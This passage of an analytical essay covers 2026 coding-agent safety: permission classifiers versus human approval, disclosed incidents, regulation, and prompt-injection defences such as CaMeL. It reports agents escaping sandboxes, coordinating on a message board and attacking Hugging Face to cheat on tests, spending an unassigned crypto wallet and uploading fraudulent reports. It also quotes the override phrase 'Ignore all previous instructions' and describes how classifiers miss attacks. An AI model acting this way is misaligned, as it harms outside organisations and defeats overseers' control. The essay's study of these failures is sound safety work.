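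The conditions made the task unusually easy for them. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The session was short, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. Some of the overreach was also mild. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet. The result suggests that people can judge requests tolerably well when the requests are few and clear, which had not been the case with coding agents.

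Yan also tested an arrangement closer to auto mode. A model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Users still approved the overreach 46 percent of the time. Even a reviewer that catches every problem offers limited protection if it leaves the decision to someone who tends to approve.

### Where the classifier falls short

The clearly dangerous commands in the trial were a fairly easy test for the classifier. An earlier version had missed nine of the 52 real cases of overreach from March, or 17 percent. Its true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent, a range that includes the 11 percent missed in the trial, so the two results don't conflict.

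Anthropic collected the real cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If any of the classifier's nine misses were among the refused actions, an employee had stopped something the classifier would have allowed. A careful person who knows the project may therefore add more than the half percentage point that the trial suggests.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's history on the shared server, which the user had not agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users can help by stating precisely what they want done. *Explicit authorization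 scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found that automated checks work better when the permitted scope is spelled out. For example, "Delete my local branches that are already merged" leaves much less to interpret than "clean up old branches".

People would soon go back to bypass mode if a classifier blocked too much. Anthropic's fast first check wrongly stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. A slower second check of the stopped actions cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent, but it also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate on the 52 real cases from about 7 percent to 17 percent. Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions, much as C++ library makers left out checks that slowed programs too much.

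Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but people chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to review high-stakes work by hand. The manual sessions may therefore have included more work on live databases, where mistakes can do more damage. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the harm, and it covered only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

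The most impressive figures were for prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review. But even in bypass mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time. Nearly all of the protection in this test came from the models, so the test is of little use for measuring how much auto mode adds.

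Resilient Cyber reports a more basic objection from Willison, that a classifier's decisions are probabilistic, unlike a sandbox's. The newsletter answers that auto mode is mainly an alternative to bypass mode, and that people should use both a classifier and a sandbox. Willison's objection and the newsletter's answer both seem right. A company that can work inside a tight sandbox has little reason to rely on a classifier alone, but many developers had been using neither.

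### What the new default changes

Manual mode protected users only while it was on, so a less accurate check that everyone kept on could stop more dangerous actions. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions, spread evenly over all sessions, and a quarter of the sessions run in bypass mode. Even if people reviewed every action perfectly in the other sessions, they would stop only 75. The classifier would stop about 89 if everyone used it. The engineers who built LLVM's hardened library had reached a similar conclusion about bounds checks.

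But the new default applies mainly to people who had never chosen a setting. Those who had made bypass mode their default keep it unless they agree to switch, and Anthropic has not published how many did. If most of them declined, the change will have done little for the users with the least protection.

People may also give agents more to do once the interruptions stop. In the trial, testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If people used agents so much more in auto mode that dangerous attempts also rose eightfold, the gain would disappear. Growth on that scale is conceivable. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, although this doesn't necessarily mean it does more work in total. At Nuro, one agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. Anthropic says that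 business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, but the most enthusiastic users may have adopted it first.

Developers seem to want agents to check in sometimes, but not constantly. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones and two preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected came up. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous.

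Users of auto mode can write rules that always require a prompt for certain commands or forbid them in every mode. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous deletions outright. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Rules like these work even when nobody is paying attention, but somebody has to think of them beforehand.

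For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. People may review actions well if they do it only for a few important tasks, since they would see fewer prompts and have more reason to read them.

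The advice works only if the user can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous. Kunsman knows when he is about to change a live system. But the user who asked Claude Code to clean up old branches probably thought of it as housekeeping and saw no reason to leave auto mode.

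## Agent incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

A developer who lets a coding agent run unchecked mostly risks their own work, but in the summer of 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organisations uninvolved in the tests. By mid-October the two companies had disclosed more than 20 incidents, some of them months after they happened. Governments have so far relied mainly on voluntary guidance, although California is suing OpenAI and the European Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies.

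### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents began leaving each other messages and reached the internet, although the company had meant to keep them in separate sandboxes without internet access. Some agents then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

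The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked their method. As a result, many kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it.

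Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days after agents first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

The public disclosure was quick, but one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what the May sighting meant. They rebuilt the affected system, evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. The disclosure came about eight weeks after the first warning.

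OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company blaming a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". By August, OpenAI was attributing most of the intrusion to a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had never intended to release. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report in late July with OpenAI's seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August and called the incident a "warning shot".

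### Incidents that came out months later

OpenAI had no settled rule for telling the public about such cases. After outside researchers publicised another one, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing them, Gizmodo reported. In September it published six reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally.

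By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest entries dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

In one of the four, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. An automated grader, which should have penalised this, marked some of the agent's answers as correct. In another, on 26 June, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI noticed in September and published the case in October.

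The delays were avoidable. The most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, was public within ten days. In that case, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

In June, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of about three months can itself cause harm, because by then a website's operators may have deleted the logs showing what the agent accessed.

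Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) dates the breaches at three of the affected organisations only to the summer, which is too vague to show how long Anthropic took to disclose them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

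### Whether anyone can count the incidents

Companies could compare their vulnerabilities because they shared a catalogue and a way of classifying bugs. With agents, it isn't even clear what counts as one incident. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The same agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and a third party's application on another cloud platform. This is one incident if the whole operation is counted once, three if each victim is counted separately, and several hundred if each attacking agent is.

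Incidents also lack common identifiers. Forlini does not name the government website in the hospital bed case. The Medicare breach also happened in June and involved a government site with health data, so someone compiling a list from news reports could easily count one incident twice or merge two into one.

The US government has proposed a definition of a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term for an incident in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards and guidance for the US government.) The paper defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

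Under this definition, actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker supplied the instruction. If an agent leaks a password while looking for a shortcut, that is a control incident, but the same leak is not primarily one if the agent was following instructions on a web page. The distinction is useful to a lab that wants to know whether its model ignores limits, but a company that wants to know how much harm its agents cause would have to count both kinds of incident.

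Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because the models were following instructions to attack, but their operators did not intend them to attack real companies. Anthropic treated this as a fault in the models' behaviour. Another company might record the same events as a configuration error without mentioning the models.

There is no agreed scale of severity either. OpenAI marked two of its four October cases "critical". The three agencies advise each organisation to set its own severity scores and leave a common approach to future work. Until there is a common scale, a "critical" incident at OpenAI can't be compared with incidents at Anthropic or Google.

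Public databases do not solve these problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) reports a company's warning that its future models might be dangerous. The monitor labels this entry a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no harm had occurred, and marks its explanation as AI-generated. The distinction is sensible, but this hazard is not a near-miss in the US agencies' sense, because no agent had done anything. A total that included such entries would partly measure how much journalists write about AI.

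Some companies do have a legal duty to report incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives developers of such models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Both laws define these terms mostly by grave outcomes, such as death or serious injury, so a download of hospital bed data would probably not qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but the company still had to work out a policy for lesser ones. Poireault (2026) reported for Infosecurity Magazine that a separate US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure still lacked detailed rules in September.

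*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make, including who reports to whom, whether near-misses count, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. The answers depend on the system's purpose. Engineers will describe their mistakes more freely if nobody can identify them, but a regulator can't fine an anonymous company. NIST's slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), similarly distinguish between exchanging safety knowledge continually and formally notifying a government. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed information sharing, and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users, as unfinished work.

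Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often they happen, because that also depends on the number of agent runs in which something could have gone wrong. If OpenAI's agents completed a million runs between January and mid-October, 19 incidents would be one in about 53,000 runs, compared with one in about 53 million if they completed a billion.

The cluster of cases in May and June is also impossible to interpret without that number. OpenAI's agents may have behaved unusually badly in those months, or the company may just have been running more of them, since it was starting training runs for several new models. Its investigators also searched that period with particular care after July, which would have turned up more cases. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so the number of known incidents could rise even if its agents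 improve.

OpenAI's August account charts how often agents probed systems outside their task and shows the rate rising during a training run, so the company can evidently measure such rates. Publishing them regularly, with the number of runs they are based on, would be more informative than another list of cases. The figures would need to separate tests with reduced safeguards from customers' everyday use. Most of the incidents described here came from training and testing, so they are a poor guide to how often a customer's coding agent deletes the wrong files.

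### Two sets of voluntary guidance

On 1 May 2026, eleven days before an OpenAI agent left the first message on what became the message board, six cybersecurity agencies published advice on using agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate et al., 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad access. It also suggests checking first whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. CISA (2026) emphasized the advice on access in its announcement.

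Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The case of the user who asked Claude Code to clean up old branches shows what this could mean in practice. The mistake is contained if the agent's credentials let it delete only local copies, and reversible if the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days. The system is resilient if the team can carry on working in the meantime. None of these protections depends on the agent understanding the request or on the user reading a prompt.

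The guidance illustrates the danger of broad privileges with a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid friction, the company gives it wide access to payments, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

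NIST, the NSA and CISA followed this in October with *Key Practices*, which gives advice to the companies that build the most capable agents. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where the May guidance uses "agentic AI", although its definition would cover an ordinary coding agent.

| | May 2026 guidance | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Six agencies from five countries | Three US agencies |
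| Main audience | Governments, critical infrastructure and businesses that build, sell or use agents | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision |
| Privileges | The minimum for the task; temporary credentials for high-impact actions; agents may not change their own privileges | The minimum for the task; single-use infrastructure where possible |
| Defaults | In uncertain cases, the agent stops and refers the matter to a person | Network access only to approved destinations, where possible, through a monitored gateway |
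| Legal force | None | None |

The agencies' May guidance says a person should approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Three months later, however, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, which leaves many such decisions to a classifier. Anthropic could reply that the agencies also recommend having a second agent check tasks against policy, and that people caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's own trial. Requiring approval only for high-impact actions is more realistic than requiring it for every action, but somebody still has to identify the high-impact ones in advance.

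Following the advice literally would also be expensive, because a software company that limited agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks could hardly use them on the code its customers depend on. Many developers already used agents on such code, and the agencies had no way to stop them.

The October practices more directly address what went wrong at OpenAI. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) lists all ten under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI had restarted its evaluations in July after fixing the faults it knew about, but without realizing that its agents had been communicating. The agencies also recommend restricting agents to intended communication channels and designing security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes.

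Officials had started on this work before the intrusion. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May, set out the government's plan for it and cited the AI Action Plan that the White House had published the previous July. The incidents probably changed the content of the practices more than the decision to write them.

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. A company can ignore all three without breaking any rule in the document. In December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026) criticised the agencies for leaving the victims of such incidents exposed. The agencies do ask companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. That would help an organisation that knows which company's agents attacked it, but Hugging Face disclosed its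 intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alert.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

OpenAI's publications contain evidence for both sides. The state can point out that one of the company's teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI can point out that it called the attack "unprecedented" at the time, and that few people had expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves. The main question is probably how specific a warning has to be. OpenAI did not foresee this particular attack, but it was testing models for their ability to break into computers, with safeguards reduced, and knew that some had already got past their restrictions.

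The suit could also lead companies to disclose less. OpenAI voluntarily published a detailed account of what its staff had missed. If that account helps California win, lawyers at other companies will advise saying less about future incidents. A law requiring every company to report the same facts would reduce this effect.

### The AI Act and research testing

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or €1.2 billion for a company with sales of €40 billion.

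Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

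*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings in the inquiry could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials had sent requests for information and were "currently assessing the replies". The Commission has not publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law.

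Both companies may argue that the law does not apply. The Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on them. The attack on Hugging Face also took place about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. But people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 2 also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, which might help the Commission, although neither company meant to test its agents on real organisations.

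The exemption makes sense if an experiment affects only the people running it. A laboratory should be able to test whether a model can write an attack without meeting every rule for a finished product. But companies often test their most capable models with reduced safeguards, and the summer's incidents showed that these tests can affect people outside the company. If the exemption covers such tests too, the Act would apply least during testing, when an agent may be most dangerous.

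### Whether to regulate now

In early 2026, a legislator who wanted to make agents safer might well have required a person to approve every action. Later that year, Anthropic's trial suggested that a classifier catches far more of the dangerous commands than human reviewers do. Such a law would have prevented companies from replacing human approval with the classifier, and amending it might have taken years. People who oppose early regulation can reasonably expect other rules to become outdated in the same way while agents are changing this fast.

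They can also argue that the known harm has been modest. Australia's prime minister said the effects of the Medicare breach were minor, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, without a law requiring it. Officials also can't yet agree on what counts as a severe incident, which would make it hard to set a fair penalty for one.

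The first argument for acting sooner is that the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face and the operators of the Medicare portal did not choose to take part in OpenAI's experiments, and they could not have made OpenAI's agents safer by changing their own settings. A company that must pay for better containment has an obvious reason to spend too little when the risk falls on strangers. Voluntary advice may not change that, and the deadline for memory-safety roadmaps is not an encouraging precedent.

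Waiting for better evidence also assumes that the evidence will arrive. Companies hold almost all of it, and they decide what to publish and when. If a regulator waits for a reliable count of incidents before requiring anyone to report them, it may wait indefinitely.

These arguments conflict more over design than over reporting. Governments can require that victims and the authorities be told about an incident before anyone knows which safeguard works best. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already takes this approach to software vulnerabilities, requiring warnings within 24 hours.

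Under a 24-hour reporting rule for agents, the authorities would have learned of the cryptocurrency case in September instead of October. The rule would not have shortened the gap between June and September, because the 24 hours would start only when the company discovered the incident. Governments would therefore also need to require companies to monitor their agents. Otherwise, the companies that monitored least carefully would have the fewest incidents to report.

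## How far the comparison between memory errors and agent failures holds

Prompt injection resembles a memory attack closely enough that security researchers propose similar remedies for both. The comparison works less well for overreach, where there is no attacker and the harm often depends on what the user meant. That matters because the branch deletion in Anthropic's log and the intrusion into Hugging Face were both overreach.

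### Data treated as instructions

Most computers keep a program's instructions and its data in the same memory. *AI Injection Attacks*, by a browser security specialist at Microsoft, traces buffer overflows to this design, since it lets a processor run an attacker's data as code. A language model likewise takes in the user's request together with the text of a web page, and may follow instructions contained in that text.

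In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) make the comparison in more detail. They argue that defenders can't win by patching one attack at a time when nothing clearly separates code from data. For 22 months, people could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Attackers could also get round a model's safety training by encoding a forbidden request or translating it into another language. The researchers consider proving a program correct and writing it in a memory-safe language the only lasting solutions to memory errors.

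SQL injection is a third case of the same mistake. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL, and many used to paste a visitor's text straight into a command, which let visitors type in commands of their own. *Talent Isn’t a Security Strategy*, by a security engineer who worked on early versions of Internet Explorer, points out that the industry solved this by changing the defaults, not by training every developer to be perfect. Developers adopted parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The article also describes a colleague at Google who, much like the angry programmer in Gaynor's talk, explained the company's informal approach to security by saying that its engineers were "just better".

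The resemblance extends to attacks that contain no instructions. An overflow that changes isAdmin from false to true runs none of the attacker's code, which is partly why marking memory as data did not end memory attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an attacker can put misleading examples in a tool's documentation. An agent that ignores every instruction in the documentation may still copy the examples.

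However, an agent often should act on what it reads, whereas a processor doesn't need to run a to-do list as code. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent reads that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which the user would probably appreciate. If text on the page had instead led the agent to email the page's contents to a stranger, the agent would also have changed its task because of something it read. Web browsers have a similar problem because they routinely run code from strangers. Browser makers deal with it mainly by limiting what that code can reach.

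### Classifiers as mitigations

Like mitigations, classifiers stop most attacks but can't guarantee to stop them all. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a check that refuses 99 percent of forbidden actions leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit. For this reason, Willison (2025) calls 99 percent "a failing grade" in application security in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

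Suppose each injection attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past a classifier. An attacker would then have a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 300. Real attackers can also learn from failed attempts, although a company can block attackers it notices.

Models have become much harder to fool, at least with known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Of these, 36.1 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5. But *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts. Shuffled memory layouts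 also looked stronger until researchers spent years attacking them.

This objection applies less to overreach, because when an agent misreads "clean up old branches", nobody is searching for a wording that gets past the classifier. A classifier that stops 89 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's did in its trial, would therefore prevent most of the harm.

A classifier can also compare a delete command with the user's request. Memory mitigations such as shuffling can't do this, because they work the same way whatever the program is for. That comparison is what matters for overreach, though the classifier may judge wrongly.

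### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a leading attempt to separate instructions from data without trying to make the model better at telling them apart. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. The privileged model can plan the use of tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools.

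In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and records that it is untrusted.
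3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, and records that the address is untrusted too because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If they don't, the interpreter can ask the user.

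Now suppose the email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's invoices to an attacker. The privileged model never receives this text, so the program still has no step that forwards invoices. The quarantined model might follow the hidden instruction, but it can only return an address. If it returns the attacker's address, the policy stops the message or refers it to the user. Neither protection requires either model to detect an attack. Willison's original design had no such policy, so the attacker would have received the reminder.

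But somebody has to write the policies, and Willison still finds such rules hard to think through after two decades of work on application security. Asking users to approve many exceptions would also bring back approval fatigue.

CaMeL also lets untrusted data determine which of the program's existing steps run. Suppose a program emails the repair team if a report mentions a fault and the sales team if it doesn't. Whoever writes the report then decides which team gets the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this as a breach, because an attacker can't add a step, but the choice could still matter if one of the planned steps is risky.

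### What the separation costs

CaMeL agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial equipment management tasks, with one agent delegating work to four specialised agents. Using CaMeL for every agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The researchers had turned all policies off, so the loss came from the separation alone.

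Most of the failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. A rigid plan could also lead to a wrong answer. When some agents could not find data for the dates they had been given, they returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

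Turning on CaMeL's policies further reduces the number of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 simulated banking tasks. It completed 67 percent with one model and 71 percent with another when policies were off, but only 37.5 percent with both when they were on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a wider test but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw's own design completed 59. Both papers promote a competitor to CaMeL, but their results agree that its protection keeps it from completing many tasks.

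Google could accept bounds checks on its servers because they slowed its services by less than 1 percent, but few people would accept a general-purpose assistant that failed at half the tasks it could otherwise do. That loss might be tolerable for an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions about bank accounts. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs openly trade capability for security by deliberately preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

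### Towards a memory-safe language for agents

Some newer designs let an agent read data before deciding what to do next, and use a programming language to limit what it can then do. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent acts by writing short programs in a restricted form of Scala. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that tries to use a resource, such as a file or a network connection, that it has not been given access to.

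The system gives secret files extra protection by passing their contents to the program inside a wrapper. The agent can process the wrapped contents only with functions that calculate a result and do nothing else. For example, the agent can ask a separate, trusted model to summarise a secret report, but the summary also stays inside the wrapper. If the agent writes a program that would send the summary to a website, the program does not compile.

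This is prevention by construction, because the compiler rejects the program whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. The researchers put secrets in a marked folder and ran 131 trials with each of two models, and neither leaked anything. Without the wrapper, one of them leaked secrets in 8 of 11 trials in which the user asked for them directly or pretended to be authorized to see them.

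Models completed about as many tasks with the protection as without it. On simulated customer-service work, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On coding tasks, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent. The reusable part of the system is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the customer-service tools needed a few hundred more for each of two businesses.

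These results are the best evidence that agents could have something like a memory-safe language, but the protection would have limits like Rust's. The guarantee stops when the agent starts an outside program, as Rust's does when a program calls a C library, and coding agents start outside programs constantly. The protection also depends on somebody marking the secret files correctly. And if an agent has permission to delete branches, the compiler will accept a program that deletes the wrong ones.

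Zhou and colleagues built a similar system in Haskell and report that it completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on. That advantage is uncertain, because Garby and colleagues cite results of 8 and 7 tasks out of 21, apparently from an earlier version of the experiment. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a worst case in which any agent that read an attack obeyed it completely. None of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with policies on, compared with up to 42 percent with policies off. But the policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks one model completed from 523 to 351.

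Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents can be unsafe together even if CaMeL protects each one. In their demonstration, one agent read a database containing a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent then included a summary of the data in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. When instructions and data were also sent separately between agents, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

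*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tools. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL might detect a missing approval only at the last step, after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and has the model repair the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the two-model design to agents that operate a computer's screen, but warns that the design does not necessarily stop attackers from manipulating the data these agents use.

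Garby and colleagues also found leaks in how CaMeL tracks data. A program could reveal whether a bank balance was above some threshold by skipping a step, because the interpreter updated its records only for steps it ran. Their own language has a machine-checked proof that its tracking misses no such leak. An agent written in it completed 75 percent of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, about twice CaMeL's rate with policies on. It did better partly because the agent's plan can declare a particular piece of untrusted data acceptable. Like an unsafe block in Rust, this exception is visible to anyone who reviews the code. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both times through such an exception.

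### Harm that depends on what the user meant

Whether something is a memory error doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Writing an eleventh item into a ten-item list is wrong in any program, whether it's a game or a bank's software. Overreach by an agent does depend on intent, because deleting the branches on the shared server would have been correct if the user had meant those copies. A later paper by Christodorescu's group, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), argues that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend too much on context for a formal policy language to capture them.

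But memory safety does not require a definition of harm either. It is a property that many harmful attacks violate, and other methods handle logic errors. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a comparable property for agents, which is that only trusted information may determine an agent's plan for which tools to use and when. Software can enforce that rule without a definition of what the user would regret.

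The usefulness of a property like this depends on the share of failures it covers. Vulnerability counts showed that preventing memory errors was clearly worthwhile, but nobody can yet calculate a similar share for agents. The cases OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest the share could be much lower, since most of them seem to have begun with an agent's own decisions rather than hostile text. But prompt injection may be more common in everyday use than in the companies' tests.

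The rules for an agent also have to change with each task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have no other access. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by now it may have read text written by strangers. Rust's compiler applies the same rules to every program, whereas someone has to write new ones for each request to an agent. A model could write them, but if it misread the request, the rules would contain that mistake.

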